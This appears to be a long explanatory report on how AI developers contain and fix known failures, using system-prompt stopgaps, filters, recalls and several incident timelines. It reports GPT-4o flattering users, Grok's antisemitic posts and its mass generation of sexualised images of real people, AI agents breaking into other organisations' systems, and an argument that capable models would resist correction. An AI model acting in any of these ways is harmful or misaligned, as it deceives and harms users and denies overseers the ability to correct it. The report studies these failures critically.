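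The operator then has to run a second model on every request or answer, and this filter will block some harmless ones. Suppose the invented chatbot gives a million answers a day, and 480 of them contain a wrong dose. A filter that catches 95% of the wrong answers and mistakenly blocks 0.1% of the others would block 456 wrong answers and about 1,000 harmless ones, so more than two-thirds of the blocked answers would be harmless.

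Anthropic accepted filters that sometimes catch harmless requests so that it could release Claude Fable 5 sooner. The filters send requests on certain topics, such as cybersecurity, to a less capable model. In a statement that it quotes in the Opus 5 prompt, Anthropic says it tuned them conservatively to release the model "both safely and quickly". On average, they act in fewer than 5% of sessions.

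A filter leaves the model itself unchanged. Someone who words a question in a way the filter misses still gets the wrong dose, and the fault returns in full if the developer switches the filter off. The filter can detect that an answer contains a dose, but it can't tell whether the dose is right without a reliable list of doses. The easiest filter to build would therefore block every answer that contains a dose.

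Developers can combine prompts and filters. Anthropic lists six reminders, including one about cybersecurity, that it may insert into a conversation when a classifier flags it or another condition applies. This keeps the extra text out of conversations that don't need it, but if the classifier misses a risky conversation, the model doesn't receive the instruction.

### What Anthropic has added and removed

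In *Highlights from the Claude 4 system prompt* (2025), Willison compares a system prompt to warning signs, which often hint that somebody once did something very stupid. Breunig calls such instructions hotfixes. The Claude 3.7 prompt included instructions to count letters one at a time, repeat a puzzle's conditions before solving it, and avoid hackneyed imagery in poetry.

When Claude 4 came out in May 2025, Breunig reported that all these hotfixes were gone. A new line told Claude never to begin a reply by praising the user's question. Breunig linked this line to the previous month's GPT-4o update, which had made that model flatter users. He thought the update had come too late for Anthropic to train Claude 4 against the same habit.

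He was probably wrong that every old hotfix had been permanently removed. One of his examples was a sentence stating that Donald Trump was president, which the model needed because its training data ended before the inauguration. Willison (2026), in *Changes in the system prompt between Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7*, found the same sentence in the prompt for Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. Anthropic had either kept it all along or removed it and later put it back.

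Anthropic's archive of prompts goes back to July 2024. Willison has turned it into a public history in Git, the standard tool for recording changes to code, so anyone can compare versions line by line. Each day, an automated job uses an OpenAI model to summarise any changes, because Willison doesn't trust Claude to summarise its own instructions. The table counts the changes in behavioural rules that Willison and Breunig picked out from two new releases, and all the changes in Opus 5's three dated prompts. It leaves out updates to product names and similar details.

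| Prompts compared | Rules added | Rules dropped or loosened |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 and 4.7, April 2026 (Willison) | 7, including rules on brevity, disordered eating and one-word answers | 3: actions written in asterisks, three overused words, who is president |
| Fable 5 and 5.1, September 2026 (Willison and Breunig) | 6, including rules on song lyrics, well-known characters and illegal drugs | 4: over-reliance on Claude, ending abusive chats, bullet points, how many searches to run |
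| Opus 5, 24 July to 9 November 2026 (Anthropic) | 7, including rules on children's medicines, plain writing and voting | None |

In total, 20 rules were added and seven were dropped or loosened. These counts are rough because a "rule" may be one sentence or several paragraphs, and commentators may notice a new rule more readily than a missing one. The Opus 5 row is more reliable because it compares the complete published texts. In three and a half months, Anthropic reworded one of that model's rules but didn't remove any.

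Prompts often seem to shrink when a new model arrives, judging by their line counts. *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* compares the prompt for Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, before and after it moved to a new model in September 2025. Anthropic removed 26 lines and added seven, which cut the prompt from 188 lines to 169. *claude-opus-4.8 and claude-fable-5 claude.ai system prompt diff*, an anonymous comparison of leaked chatbot prompts, shows a drop from 234 lines to 207, though nobody has verified those texts.

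The largest cut came later, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*. Tariq Shihipar of Anthropic says the Fable 5 models work better with a smaller prompt and that examples tend to constrain them. He says prompts first grew longer as models became better at understanding them, and are now getting shorter again.

These figures all fit a cycle in which a developer adds lines to the prompt while a model is in use and prunes them when the next model arrives. That is a natural time to prune because the new model behaves differently and the developer has to retest the prompt anyway. Anthropic spends time before each model release tuning Claude Code to the new model, according to its *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*. If the cycle is typical, a stopgap lasts roughly until the next model arrives, though some last much longer.

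Some prompt lines should stay because they set a policy rather than correct a fault. The copyright rules in Fable 5.1's prompt probably set a policy. Willison suspects that Anthropic added them because two music publishers had sued it a few days earlier. The full English text in Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) shows that the rules cover song lyrics, book passages, logos and cartoon characters. A better-trained model might follow these rules without a reminder, but Anthropic would still need a copyright policy.

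### Did training replace the missing lines?

Breunig inferred that Anthropic had trained Claude 4 to avoid the faults that the old hotfixes addressed. He supported this with a small test in which the new model correctly counted the Rs in "strawberry" without the instruction to count letter by letter. Willison drew a similar inference about Opus 4.7, and *Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* did so about the coding agent. Anthropic hasn't confirmed any of these inferences.

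The inference is plausible, because developers use post-training to correct such habits. But a model may also improve at counting letters because it has become more capable overall, and some of the old lines may never have had much effect. We can't distinguish between these explanations from one well-known puzzle.

Claude tended to overuse "genuinely", "honestly" and "straightforward", and the prompt for Opus 4.6 included an instruction to avoid all three words.

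| Prompt | Instruction to avoid the three words |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, February 2026 | Present |
| Opus 4.7, April 2026 | Absent |
| Fable 5, June 2026 | Absent |
| Opus 5, July 2026 | Present, with a reason added |
| Fable 5.1, September 2026 | Present, with a reason added |
| Opus 5, November 2026 | Present, with a reason added |

Willison wrote that the instruction disappeared from Opus 4.7's prompt "presumably because the new model no longer misbehaves in the same way", which may have been true of that model. By July the instruction was back, with an added explanation that such words can make Claude seem insincere. Breunig (2026), in *What We Can Learn from Claude's Fable 5.1 System Prompt*, suggested that the habit was hard to train out of Fable 5.1 or that somebody had reported it too late. A developer that deletes a line has to keep testing later models for the fault, because a new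 round of training can bring it back.

Developers also remove lines for reasons other than having trained a fault away. The sentence about Trump became unnecessary once a model's training data included his inauguration. Fable 5's rules set how many searches to run for different kinds of question, and Anthropic replaced them with a single sentence about using as many as Claude needs. Breunig thinks the old model may have followed the numbers too literally. A prompt may therefore get shorter because the developer has fixed the faults, or only because the old fixes were getting in the way.

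### Why engineers expect stopgaps to accumulate

Machine-learning engineers worried about layers of quick fixes long before chatbots. Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) described "correction cascades" in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. A team that has a model for one problem but needs to solve a slightly different one trains a second model to correct the first model's output. Other teams may then add their own corrections.

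Suppose a model overestimates delivery times by ten minutes, and a second model learns to subtract ten. If engineers later repair the first model, the combined estimate becomes ten minutes too low, so the team may leave the original fault in place. Sculley and colleagues recommended building the correction into the first model if possible. A chatbot's developer does much the same when it replaces a line in the prompt with post-training.

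Prompts can create a similar dependence. Breunig reports that instructions outside developers had written for older Claude models worked badly with Fable and Opus 5. One reviewer, Mike Taylor, got terrible results from Fable with his instructions for making presentations, and much better results after deleting a good part of them. In guidance quoted in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 capabilities*, Anthropic warns developers that existing prompts are often too prescriptive for Fable and recommends reviewing them and possibly removing old instructions.

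Anthropic's cleanup of the prompts in its own products therefore doesn't extend to its customers' prompts. A small company may still be using instructions it wrote two years and several models ago, and the employee who knew the reason for each line may have left. Breunig calls this "prompt debt", which can leave a company stuck on an old model because its prompt doesn't work with a new one.

One rule in Claude's prompts may have caused a writing problem that Anthropic later added another rule to correct. The prompt for Fable 5 discouraged bullet points, and Breunig complained that Fable 5 and Opus 5 packed short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blamed the rule, which Anthropic relaxed for Fable 5.1. In October, Anthropic added a rule to Opus 5's prompt against "compressed or clever phrasing". However, Opus 5's published prompt already allowed bullet points in July, so at least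 some of the dense style must have had another cause.

There are also small signs that nobody edits the whole prompt each time. The July prompt for Opus 5 describes the arrangement for redirecting requests from Fable as "very recent". By November, Anthropic had added two newer Fable models to the same passage but left in the words "very recent". The October rule on plain writing says to avoid asides set off by dashes, but the surrounding prompt contains many of them. Both slips are harmless, but an outdated safety rule could remain in the prompt in the same way.

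Evidence from outside the large AI companies suggests more clearly that stopgaps pile up. Shankar, Garcia and colleagues interviewed 18 machine-learning engineers for *Operationalizing Machine Learning* (2022), and some had put layers of hand-written rules on top of their models. One worked on a customer-support chatbot that suggested replies, and the team had many filters to block bad suggestions. One filter blocked any suggestion that contained a time, because the model would guess a business's opening hours.

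*Prompting in the Wild* (Tafreshipour, Imani and colleagues, 2024) examined 1,262 prompt changes in 243 public code repositories. Developers mostly added or modified text, and they mentioned only 21.9% of the changes in the notes accompanying code updates. Some changes introduced contradictions into the prompt. A missing note makes later review harder because the next engineer can't tell which fault a line was supposed to fix, though someone may still have reviewed the change. The repositories held software built on language models, so the study doesn't show how the companies that train those models manage their own prompts.

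### When a prompt change goes wrong

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. xAI said an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt had directed it to give a particular answer on a political topic. The change had bypassed the company's existing review process for prompt changes. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, prevent employees from changing them without review, and have staff monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

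Willison reproduces a deleted post about another such change. In it, Igor Babuschkin of xAI blamed an employee who had changed the prompt "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation". One person can alter a chatbot's behaviour for all its users within minutes by editing its prompt, unless the company's systems prevent it.

Publishing the prompts didn't prevent the next failure. In July 2025 Grok posted antisemitic messages and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI blamed several lines in the prompt, including an instruction not to be afraid of offending "people who are politically correct". Willison found that this instruction had never appeared in the published prompts. xAI also said that an update had left deprecated code active for 16 hours, so code that nobody had removed contributed to the incident. Willison recommended that xAI publish each prompt automatically when it takes effect,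 since updating the public copy by hand was inadequate.

Grok then developed two new problems. When users asked for its surname, it searched the web and found jokes about the earlier incident. When they asked for its opinion, it sometimes searched for Musk's opinion. xAI added lines to the prompt to stop both behaviors and published them, then added the words "even when asked" to one of the lines.

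Ian Bicking, whom Willison quotes, doubted that a prompt could explain the July failure, because other companies' models don't become racist after a small change to their instructions. If he is right, most of the fault was in Grok's weights, and the new lines in the prompt only limited its effects.

Anthropic's problems with Claude Code in spring 2026 allow a direct comparison between prompt changes and ordinary software changes. Users had complained since early March that the agent had become worse, and Anthropic eventually traced the complaints to three separate changes.

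| Change | Introduced | Reversed or fixed | Time in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| A lower default for how long the model reasons | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A programming error that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
| Length limits in the system prompt | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

The length limits were a stopgap for Opus 4.7, which tended to write too much. The instruction limited the model to 25 words between actions and 100 in a final answer, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks, found no decline on its chosen tests, and released it with the new model.

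Anthropic then removed lines from the prompt one at a time, a method called ablation, and ran a wider set of tests. One test showed that the length limits had reduced performance by 3%. The older Opus 4.6 was affected too, because Anthropic had also applied the limits to models that didn't have the fault. The company removed the limits immediately.

The programming error lasted almost four times as long, although it had passed all the checks that software engineers recommend, including several human and automated code reviews and tests of individual parts and of the whole system. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it. After users reported the symptoms, Anthropic needed more than a week to find and confirm the cause. Code review therefore does not guarantee that a software fault will be caught, and this prompt fault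 was quicker to find and reverse.

A prompt is harder to test thoroughly than code. Engineers who fix a program usually add a regression test, which fails if the fault comes back. Later they can delete an old workaround, run the tests and see whether anything breaks. A line in a prompt can affect any answer, including ones unrelated to its purpose. For example, a limit on length made Claude worse at coding. The effect may also be too small to detect without a great many test runs.

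Suppose a model solves 70% of a set of coding tasks, and adding a line to its prompt reduces this to 67%. The developer would need about 3,750 independent attempts with each version of the prompt to have an 80% chance of detecting the drop at the usual standard of evidence. Testing the removal of each line in a 169-line prompt this way would take more than 630,000 attempts. Running the same tasks with both versions would reduce the number, but the developer would still have to repeat the work for each new model. Lines can also interact, as OpenAI suspects the changes in its GPT-4o update did. Anthropic found that its length limits were harmful in combination with other prompt changes.

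Anthropic has since promised to run a broad set of tests on each model for every change to Claude Code's prompt, and it has built tools that make changes easier to review. Instructions for one model should now apply only to that model. If a change might make the model less capable, Anthropic will test it for longer and release it gradually. With these controls, prompt changes are handled more like changes to ordinary software, but stopgaps also take longer to release.

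### What outsiders cannot see

Anthropic publishes more about its prompts than most of its competitors do. In April 2026 Willison described it as the only major AI developer to publish its chatbot's prompts, though xAI had also published some of Grok's. Anthropic's *Indicaciones del sistema de Claude Opus 4.5* (2026) marks the text that changed from one dated version to the next, so readers can see rules "coming and going just like code", as *What I learned reading Claude's system prompts* puts it.

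The public record is still incomplete. For each current model, Anthropic publishes one version of the core prompt, which it uses in some chats with web search turned off. It doesn't publish the versions it uses in other chats or the descriptions of tools such as web search. Nearly 80% of the leaked prompt that Breunig studied in 2025 was about tools. The number of stopgaps in that part could grow or shrink without any sign in the public history.

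A rule missing from a newer published prompt may also have been moved elsewhere. Fable 5's published prompt allowed Claude to end an abusive conversation after one warning, and Fable 5.1's doesn't mention this. Fable 5.1's reply to a question from Willison described a detailed rule and attributed it to a separate block of instructions. Models' descriptions of their own instructions can be wrong, but if this one is accurate, one of the seven rules the table lists as removed was moved instead.

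Anthropic doesn't publish Claude Code's prompts, so outsiders extract them from the program. The software developer Piebald (2026) had collected 515 prompts by June 2026 and recorded their changes over 216 versions. OpenAI's models can also come with hidden instructions. Willison (2025) found that GPT-5 could give the current date even when he used it through the API without adding a prompt of his own. A business customer may therefore be testing its product against hidden instructions that the developer can change.

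Even a complete history of a prompt would rarely explain why a line had changed. Fable 5's prompt included a passage that discouraged users from relying on Claude too much, and Anthropic removed it for Fable 5.1. Breunig suggested that the passage might have made Claude end conversations too abruptly, which would be a good reason to remove it, or that people might have been using Claude less, which would be a worse one. Anthropic's test results might show which is right, but they aren't public.

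Filters are even harder to track. A user may notice one when it blocks or redirects a request, but can't see which examples the developer trained it on, how strict its setting is, or when either last changed. Anthropic's figure for Fable 5's filters, fewer than 5% of sessions, was still in the Opus 5 prompt in November, after two newer Fable models had come out. The prompt includes no separate figure for either.

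## How long do known failures stay live?

Developers usually act on a known failure within days or weeks, but their first response often leaves the cause in place. Removing the cause can take months. Google blocked a label in its photo app because of an offensive error, and eight years later it still had not restored the label.

The table gives the dates for six failures, including the update that made GPT-4o flatter users and the goblin habit of OpenAI's models. In the other four, Google's photo app labelled Black people as gorillas, the chatbot Grok turned photos of real people into sexualised images, and driverless taxis run by Waymo, a sister company of Google, passed stopped school buses and, in a separate case, failed to stop for a flooded road.

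| Failure | First report | Developer's acknowledgement | Containment | Remediation | Main cause of delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google Photos' labels | Mid-2015 | Soon after the report | Google removed the label soon after the report | None visible by May 2023 | No fix that Google trusted enough |
| GPT-4o's flattery | 24 to 27 April 2025 | 27 April | New system prompt, 27 April | Rollback, 28 to 29 April, with further work to follow | Noticing the fault, then moving users back |
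| Waymo and school buses | 22 September 2025 | October 2025 | No suspension at school hours | Hotfix, 5 to 17 November, but violations continued | Checking and gradual release, then an incomplete fix |
| OpenAI's goblins | November 2025 | November 2025 | Nerdy personality retired in mid-March 2026, prompt line by 23 April | Cleaned training data, too late for GPT-5.5 | Late diagnosis, then the wait for another training run |
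| Grok's image edits | By early January 2026 | Early January | Partial limits on 9 and 14 January | Not established | A choice to keep the feature running |
| Waymo and flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 20 April | Limits on where and when cars drive, 20 April | In development on 6 May | No finished fix |

The last column involves some judgement, because companies rarely explain why they didn't act sooner and most delays have more than one cause.

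### Google's missing gorillas

Google released its Photos app in May 2015, with software that labelled the people, places and objects in users' pictures. A couple of months later, Jacky Alciné, a Black software developer, complained on Twitter that the app had labelled photos of him and a friend as gorillas. A senior Google employee quickly apologised and said the team had removed the label, according to PhoneArena's *Google Photos tags dark-skinned people as gorillas, executive apologizes*.

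This contained the failure completely, because the app could no longer apply the label to anyone. But Google had also promised "longer-term fixes", and more than two years later Wired's *When It Comes to Gorillas, Google Photos Remains Blind* (2018) reported that one of them was removing gorillas and some other primates from the app's labels. In May 2023 the app still couldn't find a gorilla in a user's pictures, according to PetaPixel's *Google’s Photos App is Still Unable to Find Gorillas* (2023).

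Image recognition improved greatly in those eight years, so a lack of technical progress can't fully explain the delay. The New York Times' *Google's Photo App Still Can't Find Gorillas. And Neither Can Apple's* (2023) attributes the delay to the companies' fear of repeating the mistake. Margaret Mitchell, who worked with the Photos team after the incident, supported removing the label "at least for a while", according to a news article reposted on ttef.in.

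A company that wants to restore such a label has to show that the error has become extremely rare, and that takes a very large test. Suppose the true error rate is p, and testers check n photos of people without finding a single error. The chance of getting such a clean result by luck is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95% confident that the rate is below p, the testers need that chance to be no more than 5%, which requires about

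n = 3 ÷ p

Testers would need about three million suitable photos, with no errors, to show that the app mislabels fewer than one person in a million. If the app handled a billion photos of people, an error rate of one in a million would still produce 1,000 insulting labels. Even with a much better model, Google might not have a test result good enough to justify the risk.

The block inconvenienced few users, since few need to search their own photos for gorillas, and that probably helps explain why it lasted. A block that costs the company almost nothing also gives it little reason to finish fixing the model. Outsiders can't tell from a missing label whether the current model would still make the mistake, so they don't know when it was fixed, or whether it ever was.

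### Grok's image edits

Grok is built into the social network X. On 29 December 2025, X gave users a feature for altering real photos, according to The Independent's *Grok flooded X with over 3 million sexualized images*. People used it to digitally undress others, including children, without their consent.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, used a statistical model to estimate that Grok produced just over three million sexualised images in 11 days. The New York Times (2026) gave a more conservative estimate of 1.8 million, counting only images of women. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

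X knew of the problem by the start of January, when its Safety account posted a statement that the company later gave the BBC as its response (Cress and McMahon, 2026, *UK media watchdog opens formal investigation into X*). Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on Monday 5 January and gave it until Friday to explain what it was doing to protect users (Ofcom, 2026). By Tuesday, governments around the world were objecting (Chan, 2026, *Elon Musk’s Grok chatbot draws global backlash for generating sexualized images*).

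X then limited the feature in stages. On 9 January it restricted image editing to paying users. On 14 January it added technical restrictions on editing images to undress people, The Independent reports. X also said it would block all users from generating images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to a statement quoted by LBC, a British broadcaster.

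The new limits also had gaps. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites reports that people in the UK, France and Belgium could still generate images of real people in swimwear on the morning of 15 January. It adds that the changes reportedly covered Grok's public posts but not the Grok assistant inside X, although X's statement mentioned both. Nine Reuters journalists then tested the chatbot and found that it still sometimes produced sexualised images, even when they told it that the person in the photo hadn't consented (Reuters, *Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images*, 3 February 2026).

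The failure therefore stayed live for at least about four weeks after it was known, counting from Ofcom's message to the Reuters article. Most of the harm may have come well before the article. Three million images in 11 days is about 270,000 a day. At that rate, Grok would have made more than a million sexualised images between Ofcom's message on 5 January and the first restriction four days later.

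X could have stopped this by withdrawing a feature it had offered for only a week, without first diagnosing anything in Grok's weights or waiting for a better filter. Withdrawal would also have prevented harmless edits, and some users might have switched to other tools. But X could have restored the feature once it had tested the restrictions, so the delay looks much more like a business decision than a technical one.

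The UK regulator's response was slow and covered only part of the problem. Ofcom opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. In February, it said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app because UK law covers chatbots only in certain circumstances. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence on X but hadn't decided whether the company had broken the law. The developer, by then called SpaceXAI, had stopped UK users of the Grok app from generating pornographic content, according to *UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions* (2026). This restriction came nine months after X's first.

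A European Union ban on AI tools that digitally undress people took effect in December 2026. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needs more such rules or better enforcement of the ones it already had, and treats the European Commission's investigation of Grok as the test.

### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus while its red lights flash and its stop arm is out. In autumn 2025 some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for a bus and then drove on too early.

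Waymo gives a detailed chronology in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), a form that the US road-safety regulator requires for a recall. The cars already had a feature that kept them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After that, the software sometimes treated a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and moved it. The feature and the new prediction method together caused the failure. OpenAI similarly suspects that several changes combined to make GPT-4o flatter people.

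The Waymo recall is a useful comparison because Waymo owns every car and can update all of them, much as the developer of a hosted model can update the model for all its users. However, Waymo doesn't state in the recall report whether the fault was in trained weights or in ordinary code.

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo finishes most of the rollout of the faulty release |
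| 22 September | A car passes a bus in the first event that Waymo later traces to the fault |
| October | Engineers identify the behaviour and write a fix |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation |
| 30 October | A Waymo safety committee approves an urgent release |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo updates the cars in stages |
| 2 December | Waymo decides to file a recall |
| 12 January 2026 | A car with the updated software passes a bus in Austin, Texas |

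NHTSA acted on media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), so the public and Waymo's engineers were investigating at about the same time. Because Waymo gives no exact day for its diagnosis, the known failure stayed live for somewhere between 18 and 47 days before the update was complete. The record is clearest for the last 18 days, when Waymo took six days to start releasing the approved fix and 12 more to update about 3,000 cars. Waymo owned every car and still took 18 days for these steps, though that was less than the five weeks that browser users waited for a finished security fix.

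The fix didn't end the violations. The Austin school district reported five more in November, after Waymo said it had updated the software (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). By mid-January the district had counted 24 in total (School Transportation News, *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*). Cameras on the buses recorded the violations (Education Week, 2026), so the count doesn't depend on Waymo.

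The violation on 12 January had a different immediate cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the federal accident investigator, describes a car that stopped correctly and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while children were boarding. The hotfix may have worked as intended in this case, since the software waited for an answer and the assistant gave the wrong one.

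By 17 November, Waymo's engineers had found and removed one reason why its cars passed buses, but the cars kept passing buses for months. Whether Waymo had corrected the fault by then therefore depends on whether the fault is that one cause or, as a parent would say, the behaviour itself. In its recall report, Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the behaviour, while Austin alone had documented 19 incidents by late November. Some of the incidents not covered by those citations may have had causes that the hotfix never addressed.

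In November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, because most of the incidents had happened after Waymo said the remedy was fully in place. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. The lack of citations is encouraging, but fewer school buses run during the summer, when schools are mostly closed.

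### Two decisions about stopping the cars

Waymo could have contained the school-bus failure while engineers worked on it by keeping its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school, as Austin's school district had asked. In an email on 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office asked Waymo whether it had done so or planned to (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Waymo told the district that it disagreed with the district's assessment of the risk and wouldn't stop, according to Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025).

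Waymo had an argument for continuing the service, because it believed that after the November update its cars handled school buses better than human drivers did. Suspending the service would presumably have led some passengers to travel with human drivers instead. The January incident gives this argument some support, because five other vehicles passed the same bus. But the argument depends on the update having worked, and the district's cameras were already recording new violations. Suspending service for only a few hours a day would also have cost Waymo less than a full shutdown.

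The company acted differently five months later, on 20 April 2026, when an empty Waymo car detected a flooded stretch of a 40 mph road, slowed down and kept going. The same day, Waymo changed its cars' maps and weather rules to bar them from driving at times and in places with a high risk of such floods. It describes these steps in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), which it filed on 6 May while still developing the final remedy.

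The recall covers software going back to March 2022, so the weakness may have existed for about four years before anyone recognised it. After that, cars were probably exposed to it for less than a day, if the new limits kept them away from every dangerous flood. The lack of a final remedy matters less to passengers as long as the limits work.

Waymo used the same kind of containment for floods that it refused to use for school buses, possibly because a flood can make a car lose control, whereas no school-bus violation had caused a collision. Another possible reason is that floods are rare, so avoiding them loses Waymo little business, while school buses run on most weekday mornings.

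### How often companies fix the flaws they know about

Security tests provide a broader sample than individual cases, which can't establish how often companies fix known problems. Cobalt, which tests companies' software by attacking it with their permission, records each weakness it finds and whether the customer later fixes it.

| Cobalt's results | All software tests | Tests of language-model applications |
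|---|---|---|
| Serious flaws that customers fixed (2025 report) | 69% | 21% |
| Serious flaws that customers fixed (2026 report) | Not compared here | 38% |
| Share of all findings that were serious (2026 report) | 12% | 32% |

The 2025 fix rates come from a white paper by Cobalt, and the other figures from Cobalt's *One in Five Experienced an LLM Security Incident in the Last Year*. In both years, language-model applications had the lowest fix rate of any type the firm tests.

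Cobalt's *State of LLM Application Security Report* found that serious language-model flaws took an average of 19 days to fix, the shortest time for any type of flaw. Cobalt explains that the average includes only flaws that customers fixed, and that these tend to be the easy ones. Suppose a company has 100 serious flaws, fixes 21 of them in an average of 19 days, and has left the other 79 open for 100 days each. The 100 flaws have then been live for an average of 83 days, and that average will keep rising while any of the 79 stay open.

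The median time to fix is more revealing here because it counts all flaws, including those still unfixed. It is the point by which half of them have been fixed, and customers who have fixed only 21% or even 38% haven't reached it. Project Zero's average of 52 days for ordinary software leaves out unfixed flaws, as the 19-day figure does, but companies had fixed 93% of the flaws in that study, so the omission changes little. Comparing 19 days with 52 would suggest that companies repair language-model applications almost three times as fast, even though most of the serious flaws in those applications were still unfixed.

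Cobalt's customers mostly build products on models, and many probably use a model that another company trained. They can change their own code, rewrite their prompts and limit what the model can do, but they can't retrain it. A flaw in the model's own behaviour may therefore stay open because the company that knows about it can't remove it. This would produce a low fix rate even if the companies that train models responded quickly to every report.

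Infosecurity Magazine's *Organizations Found to Address Only 21% of GenAI-Related Vulnerabilities* reports more than 2,700 tests in the 2025 dataset, but these cover all kinds of software, and the sample for language models may be small. The customers chose to pay for a test, so they may be more careful than other companies. Cobalt sells testing and benefits when AI security looks poor. The gap between 21% and 69% is too wide to dismiss on those grounds. The rise to 38% a year later is harder to interpret, because customers may have become better at fixing these flaws or Cobalt may have tested different applications.

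### Why a known failure stays live

Sometimes a known failure stays live because nobody has a fix yet. Waymo had none for its problem with floods in May 2026, and Google probably had none for its photo labels in 2015. More engineers or better diagnostic tools might shorten the delay, but the developer can't predict its length because it doesn't yet know what the repair will involve.

In other cases the developer has a fix but must still check whether it works. Waymo's hotfix spent its last 18 days in approval, validation and gradual release. Checking a fix takes longer when the failure is rarer, as with the gorilla label. Google may have first waited for a fix and later, as image recognition improved, for evidence that the fix worked.

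A correction can also be ready too late for a model's training run, as OpenAI's goblin fix was for GPT-5.5. This delay has no real equivalent in ordinary software, where an engineer can usually add a small fix to the current version without redoing the rest of the program. It mainly affects faults that are too minor for a separate fine-tune. OpenAI added a line to a prompt to stop GPT-5.5 from mentioning gremlins, but it would surely have done more if the model had been giving wrong doses.

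Finally, a company may be able to stop a failure but decide not to, because people want the product or because stopping would cause other problems. X kept its image feature running, and Waymo kept its cars running during school hours. GPT-4o is a less clear example, because OpenAI kept the model in service after the rollback while it worked on longer-term improvements. Some flattery may have remained, and the date when users stopped receiving it is unknown.

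These causes can operate at the same time, because some delay the fix and others prolong users' exposure. A fix can be late because none exists yet, testing is unfinished or it missed a training run. These reasons alone don't explain why users remain exposed, since the developer of a hosted model can nearly always restrict the product or turn it off. Google had no good fix for its photo labeling, but nobody saw the offensive label after Google removed it. When users remain exposed after the developer has understood the failure, part of the delay comes from the developer's decision that the product is worth the harm.

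That decision can be right, since a chatbot that mentions goblins is still useful and shutting it down would be absurd. But it can also rest on a mistaken belief about how well a fix has worked, as may have happened with Waymo's November update. In the six cases, developers contained failures fastest when they had little to lose by doing so. Google lost a label that hardly anyone needed, OpenAI changed a few lines of instructions, and Waymo avoided some wet roads. X hesitated when it stood to lose a popular feature, and Waymo when it stood to lose its morning customers. Six cases are too few to prove a rule, but they suggest that what a developer would lose by containing a failure affects known exposure at least as much as the difficulty of the repair.

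### The failures that nobody hears about

All six failures became publicly known, and such failures aren't typical. Developers and journalists have little reason to publicize a small fault that was fixed in an afternoon, but more people have time to notice and complain about one that lasts for months.

Public cases can severely distort the average correction time if slow corrections are more likely to become public. Suppose a developer corrects 80 faults in one day each and 20 faults in 60 days each. The average is 12.8 days and the median is one day. If the public hears about one in 40 of the quick corrections and half of the slow ones, it learns of two quick corrections and ten slow ones, with an average of about 50 days and a median of 60. Anyone relying on these cases would think the developer normally took two months, although it corrected four out of five faults within a day.

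A published average can also be too low, because some slow cases never become public either. A model might give slightly worse advice to people who write in a particular dialect, which no single user could detect by comparing a few answers. The developer may discover the difference in its own tests and leave it for a later model to fix. Nobody outside would know about the failure, so no published average would include it. If the developer in the example also had ten such faults, each live for a year, its true average would rise from 12.8 days to about 45.

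The available dates also depend on who had to publish them. Waymo's rows are the most precise in the table because US recall rules required the company to submit a chronology. Much of Grok's timeline, which includes no confirmed date for a lasting repair, comes from regulators and journalists. OpenAI published its accounts of the flattery and the goblins voluntarily, so it could leave out anything it preferred not to discuss, including the day it found the goblins' cause.

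## How much does slow correction matter when a failure is dangerous?

Slow correction matters most when the developer can't fully contain a failure while fixing the cause. If the developer can switch the model off, retraining may take months without exposing anyone to further harm. But the developer first has to know something is wrong. When AI agents broke into other organisations' systems in 2026, their developers took between eight days and about three months to notice, far longer than they took to halt the tests once they knew.

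### Why a slow correction could be catastrophic

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who expect superhuman AI to cause human extinction, argue in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that AI models are "grown, not crafted". Amodei describes models similarly, but Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic because they expect a sufficiently capable model to resist correction. They compare building such a model to launching a space probe, which engineers can't bring back for repairs.

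Slow correction can also be dangerous if the model doesn't resist. A failure keeps doing harm for as long as it reaches people, so in the simplest case

harm = rate × time to containment

Here the time runs from the start of the failure, so it includes the time before anyone notices. A stopgap that only partly works adds a second term:

harm = (initial rate × time to containment) + (remaining rate × time from containment to remediation)

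Suppose an AI agent that tidies customers' files deletes ten files an hour by mistake. Its developer notices after 24 hours and acts two hours later. The table shows how many files customers lose, depending on what the developer does and how long it then takes to remove the cause.

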